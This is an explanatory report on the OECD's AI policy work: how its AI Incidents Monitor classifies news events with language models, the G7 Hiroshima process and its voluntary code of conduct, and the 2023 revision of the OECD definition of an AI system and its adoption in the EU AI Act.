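1. AIM retrieves events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". It analyses about 1,000 a day.
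2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat this with the text of each article about the event. The most common label among the articles becomes the event's label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, which AIM selects by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
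5. AIM converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with the new event. If none do, AIM creates a new entry.

In the OECD's example of the third step, the models first label an event an incident, then label two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If the models label none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

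Checking the articles helps correct mistakes from misleading summaries. However, the articles aren't always independent, because many outlets print the same news agency story. A single agency reporter who makes a near miss sound like an injury could cause the incident to be labelled as an injury.

AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that AIM is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A fatal crash, the investigation and the trial could therefore appear as three separate incidents.

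Small error rates also matter a great deal because only about 1% of the events become entries. If the models wrongly accepted just 0.5% of the irrelevant events, they would add about five false entries a day, half of a daily output of ten. The OECD's methodology doesn't include the rate of this error.

The 2023 version of AIM used older machine-learning techniques instead of language models. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), who developed AIM with the OECD, reported that it had detected more than 12,000 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024. The OECD has been relabelling older entries with the new method, so that total may not match AIM's current figure for the same period. Until the relabelling is complete, an apparent change around November 2024 could be due only to the change of method.

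The OECD gives inconsistent figures for how much news AIM scans. Its 2023 announcement describes a platform that scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. According to the methodology, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day. The service may have changed, or someone may have confused sources with articles.

The methodology also gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards AIM adds each day, about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* found that AIM had added an average of about 330 reports a month over part of a year, or about 11 a day, which is closer to the lower figure.

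### Press coverage and actual harm

AIM can only count harms that reach the news. A car crash is visible and easy to report, but someone rejected by a biased credit-scoring system may never learn why, let alone tell a journalist. Countries with more news outlets are also likely to have more entries, even if AI does no more harm there.

Trends in AIM's incident counts are especially difficult to interpret. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the rise in incidents as "exponential", and the organisation's 2023 announcement pointed to rapid growth in incidents involving generative AI since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Journalists wrote far more about AI in general after that release. Harm probably did increase as more people used these systems, but readers can't tell from AIM's totals how much of the rise reflects more harm and how much reflects more coverage. Comparing the number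 of incidents with the total number of articles about AI would help a little.

Under the definition, damage to an organisation's reputation counts as harm to property. So if a company's chatbot gives an embarrassing answer, the news coverage may cause most of the harm that makes the event an incident.

The OECD accepts that the media reports in its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) probably cover only a small subset of all incidents, and calls them a starting point. In 2023 it tried to limit editorial bias by taking each incident's details from the most reputable outlet and linking to every article. But it judged reputation by web traffic, which measures a site's popularity rather than its accuracy. The OECD also states that it doesn't verify the articles. AIM is therefore more useful for finding examples of a type of harm than for estimating how common it is.

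Other databases make different compromises. At the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, people review each incident before adding it. This should catch more of the mistakes a language model would miss, but it limits how many cases they can handle. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, invites companies to report attacks on AI systems confidentially, so it can learn about events that never reach the press. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report, it had released 32 case studies. None of the three totals measures how much harm AI causes, and comparing them directly would mostly reflect how each organisation collects its cases. It would be more useful to check how many of the human-reviewed incidents from a given month AIM had also found.

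The OECD's main plan for going beyond news reports is to let people submit incidents themselves. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the form for these submissions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from AIM, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's classification framework and its portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that filled gaps, for a total of 29.

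Only seven of the criteria on the OECD's incident reporting form are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. This makes sense for a victim who doesn't know which company's software was involved. But a report that meets only the mandatory criteria could leave out the facts a regulator needs to find the system and stop it from causing the same harm again. The OECD allows other organisations that use the form to make more of the criteria mandatory.

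The OECD's current methodology still lists open submissions as under development, along with plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Court rulings would be particularly useful for disputed cases, such as those over copyright, although they can take years.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, more than a year after the OECD published its own. The OECD lets each country decide what counts as "serious", so two governments could grade the same event differently. This matters most when an incident crosses borders. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) states that no operational criteria exist for deciding when a country should raise an incident with other governments, and proposes a common set.

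## Generative AI in 2023: support for the G7 and a revised definition

Generative AI creates new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a written request. ChatGPT brought it to a mass audience in late 2022, and by spring 2023 the leaders of the G7 wanted a common position on it. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it often relies on the OECD for analysis.

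Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. At their summit in Hiroshima in May, the leaders told their ministers to start talks on generative AI by the end of the year, in co-operation with the OECD and GPAI. These talks became known as the Hiroshima process. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign manipulation of information, including disinformation, and responsible use (Japan AISI, 2025).

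A working group of G7 officials first met on 31 May. Yoichi Iida, CDEP's chair, also chaired this group, as the title slide of his *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024) shows.

### The questionnaire

In June, Japan sent the G7's members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The OECD secretariat wrote its report in July and August and published it on 7 September, the day the G7's digital ministers met by video. One chapter used OECD data to describe how the technology had developed, and another analysed the answers to the questionnaire.

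Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it as a risk. Most also named intellectual property violations and threats to privacy, according to 上河辺 (2023) in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a review for the Japanese institute JIPDEC. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that members agreed unanimously on three of the main opportunities: higher productivity, more innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges.

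This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the leaders had already put disinformation and intellectual property on the agenda in May, and officials who filled in the form in June had good reason to repeat them. In their statement of 7 September, the ministers described the report as based on the leaders' priorities (G7, 2023). Privacy is an exception because the leaders had not listed it, although the G7's privacy regulators adopted their own statement on generative AI in June.

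The answers also came from a handful of rich governments. They show what those governments worried about but don't measure how much harm AI was doing, and AIM's rising count of generative AI incidents couldn't establish that either. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

The report's main advantage was speed. About three months after Japan sent out the questions, the negotiators had a shared list of concerns, whereas the OECD's experts and committee had taken two years to produce the classification framework.

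### From the report to a code of conduct

The OECD wrote only the first of the main texts that came out of the process in 2023:

| Text | Date | Who wrote it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on generative AI | 7 September | OECD secretariat, from governments' answers | Risks, opportunities, data on the technology |
| Ministers' statement | 7 September | G7 governments | Ten draft principles for developers |
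| Guiding principles and code of conduct | 30 October | G7 governments | Eleven voluntary actions for developers |
| Comprehensive policy framework | 1 December | G7 governments | The OECD report, guiding principles, the code and joint projects |

The ministers' draft addresses several of the concerns in the OECD's report. Under the draft, developers should be transparent by publishing what their models can and can't do. They should help with disinformation by using watermarks or similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content, and they should protect their systems against hackers and disloyal staff. Neither fairness nor intellectual property has its own principle, although the ministers promised to keep considering copyright and data protection. The final code adds an action on safeguards for the data that goes into AI systems, according to the summary in *Hiroshima AI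 Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and campaign group.

The similarities don't prove that the report shaped the draft, since both appeared on the same day. Governments also had another model in the voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included watermarking and safeguards against insider threats. The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the ministers' draft uses the same phrase.

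The report's influence is clearer in the plans for joint projects, where the ministers credited it with the idea of researching technical ways to recognise disinformation made with AI. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles, which G7 members had already accepted, also mattered because the G7 described its guiding principles as building on them.

In a July 2023 report, GPAI suggested that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a model's output before they release the model. Anyone could then check whether the model produced a given piece of content, as 上河辺 explains. This proposal was much stricter than what the governments agreed to. Under the ministers' draft, developers are to develop and deploy such techniques, but release does not depend on them.

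On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and called on developers to commit to the code. Neither the principles nor the code is binding, and the ministers had already accepted that each country might apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or both. The framework of 1 December then combined the year's work into four parts. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the OECD's report first among them.

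### Company reports on the code

The code had no way to check whether companies followed it. In March 2024, when Italy chaired the G7, ministers meeting in Trento tasked the OECD with developing one. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes the aim as monitoring companies' "voluntary application" of the code.

The OECD's solution was another questionnaire, this time for AI developers. The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asks how a company defines different types of risk, such as "unreasonable" ones, and how it identifies risks throughout an AI system's life, including before release. The final version launched on 7 February 2025, and any organisation can take part by completing it and letting the OECD publish the answers online. Seven Japanese organisations,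 including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, had said they would participate, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025).

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first reports, which came from technology and telecommunications companies and from advisory, research and educational institutions. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. The OECD found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods. According to a summary republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, it also found that few organisations beyond some large firms used watermarks and other technical ways of showing where content came from. The G7's ministers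 had asked developers for such tools two years earlier.

Critics of voluntary reporting can argue that none of this shows whether a company complies with the code. Each company describes its own conduct, and one with something to hide can choose not to report. The questions also make it fairly easy to look responsible. A company can describe its procedure for identifying risks, but readers can't tell whether staff still follow it when a release date is close. Outsiders can check a few answers, for example by generating an image and looking for the watermark, but they can't easily check a company's defences against insider threats.

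The OECD makes a more modest case for the reports. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, argued that voluntary reporting gives companies "common reference points", which can spread good practice and reduce differences between countries' rules. On this view, comparable disclosure is a first step on which governments can later build stricter requirements. Published answers also give customers and regulators a record to cite if, for example, a company reports that it tests every model before release and an accident reveals that it skipped a test.

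This reply is a convincing defence of having the reports, but it depends on the reports being comparable. Two companies that define "unreasonable" risk differently could both report that they prevent it, even if one accepts dangers that the other would not. The finding about watermarks is more useful because it identifies a specific gap. That gap may well be wider across the industry, since the companies that volunteer to report are probably among the more careful.

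The OECD has begun to revise the questionnaire. In March 2026, it announced a pilot of the new version at a Tokyo meeting of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which includes countries outside the G7. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the meeting, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

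### The new definition of an AI system

While the G7 was negotiating its code, the OECD's members were rewriting their definition of an "AI system", which determines what the AI Principles apply to. CDEP had to report on the Principles by May 2024, but member countries decided to update the definition first. The OECD wanted the text to reflect generative AI, and to finish in time to align it with rules the EU and Japan were preparing. CDEP and its working party, AIGO, approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November.

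Both versions describe a "machine-based system", but most of the rest changed:

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | It can "make" its outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
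| Effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives covers systems whose goals nobody programmed directly. ChatGPT learned partly by imitating human-written text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Its developers influenced its objectives through this training but did not write them as instructions. The OECD's other example is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules. The rules exist to protect lives, but the car has no explicit instruction to protect them.

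The new middle part of the definition describes how a system gets from input to output. In the OECD's usage, a system "infers" when it processes an input through one or more models and algorithms to compute an output. An image-recognition system, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and identifies the object they show.

Adding "content" clarifies that the Principles apply to generative AI. It does not extend them much, if at all, because the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. Replacing "real" with "physical" is also a clarification, since the old wording implied that virtual environments weren't real.

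"Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after release, such as a voice-recognition program that adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD also wanted to keep readers from misreading the old sentence on autonomy to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time.

### A chatbot, a benefits calculator and a thermostat

A chatbot meets both definitions, but applying the 2019 version takes some argument. An official would have to accept that a poem is a series of predictions about the next word, and that the chatbot's objectives are "human-defined" even though nobody wrote them down. The 2023 version avoids both problems by including "content" in its list of outputs and by covering implicit as well as explicit objectives.

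Systems that follow hand-written rules are harder to classify. Suppose a program calculates welfare payments using rules such as "if a household has two children and earns less than a certain amount, pay the higher rate". It qualifies under the 2019 definition because it makes a decision for an objective that people chose. Under the 2023 definition, it qualifies only if it also infers how to produce the payment.

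The OECD says the definition typically covers "knowledge-based approaches", in which people write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. A program that combines hundreds of medical rules to suggest a diagnosis should therefore count as AI. The welfare calculator is a borderline case. It runs its input through an algorithm, which may be enough under the OECD's broad explanation of "infers", but officials have already specified every step.

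A basic thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than the set temperature. It is hard to exclude under the 2019 definition, because it is a machine that makes a simple decision, for a human-defined objective, that affects a real environment. The 2023 definition excludes it only if comparing two temperatures doesn't count as inference. Most people would probably say it doesn't, but a digital thermostat still uses a simple algorithm. A thermostat that learns when a family usually comes home and warms the house in advance meets both definitions.

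The new definition therefore handles chatbots better and gives officials a reason to exclude simple devices, but whether a system counts as AI now depends on the meaning of "infers". The OECD acknowledged that applying a short definition would raise complex technical questions, and published an explanatory memorandum in March 2024 to help. OECD (2024) describes the memorandum as support for the Principles' "continued relevance and technical soundness".

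### The definition in law

When the OECD adopted the new text, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to use it in its AI rules. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act the following month, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Article 3 of the Act follows the OECD definition closely. Both refer to explicit or implicit objectives and inference from input, and both give the same four examples of outputs.

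The main differences concern autonomy and adaptiveness. Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which makes clear that a system can count as AI even if it never learns after its release. The Act also describes AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", almost exactly the wording the OECD had just dropped as ambiguous.

The OECD and the European Commission influenced each other's definitions. The Commission's April 2021 proposal used the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 definition, and it listed "content" among the outputs more than two years before the OECD did.

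The Act's definition is worded similarly to the OECD's but can cover different systems. Recital 12 of the Act, part of the introductory text that guides its interpretation, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" that carry out operations automatically. This probably excludes the welfare calculator and the basic thermostat, but the OECD's definition has no such exception. EU courts, not the OECD, will ultimately decide what the Act covers.

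Other lawmakers have used the OECD's definitions. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, adopted in May 2024, repeats the 2023 version almost word for word. The US Congress had used the 2019 version in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. President Biden's executive order on AI relied on that Act's definition on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD replaced the 2019 version. A country that puts an OECD definition into law makes it binding, which the OECD can't do, but it then has to amend the law to keep up with the OECD's changes.
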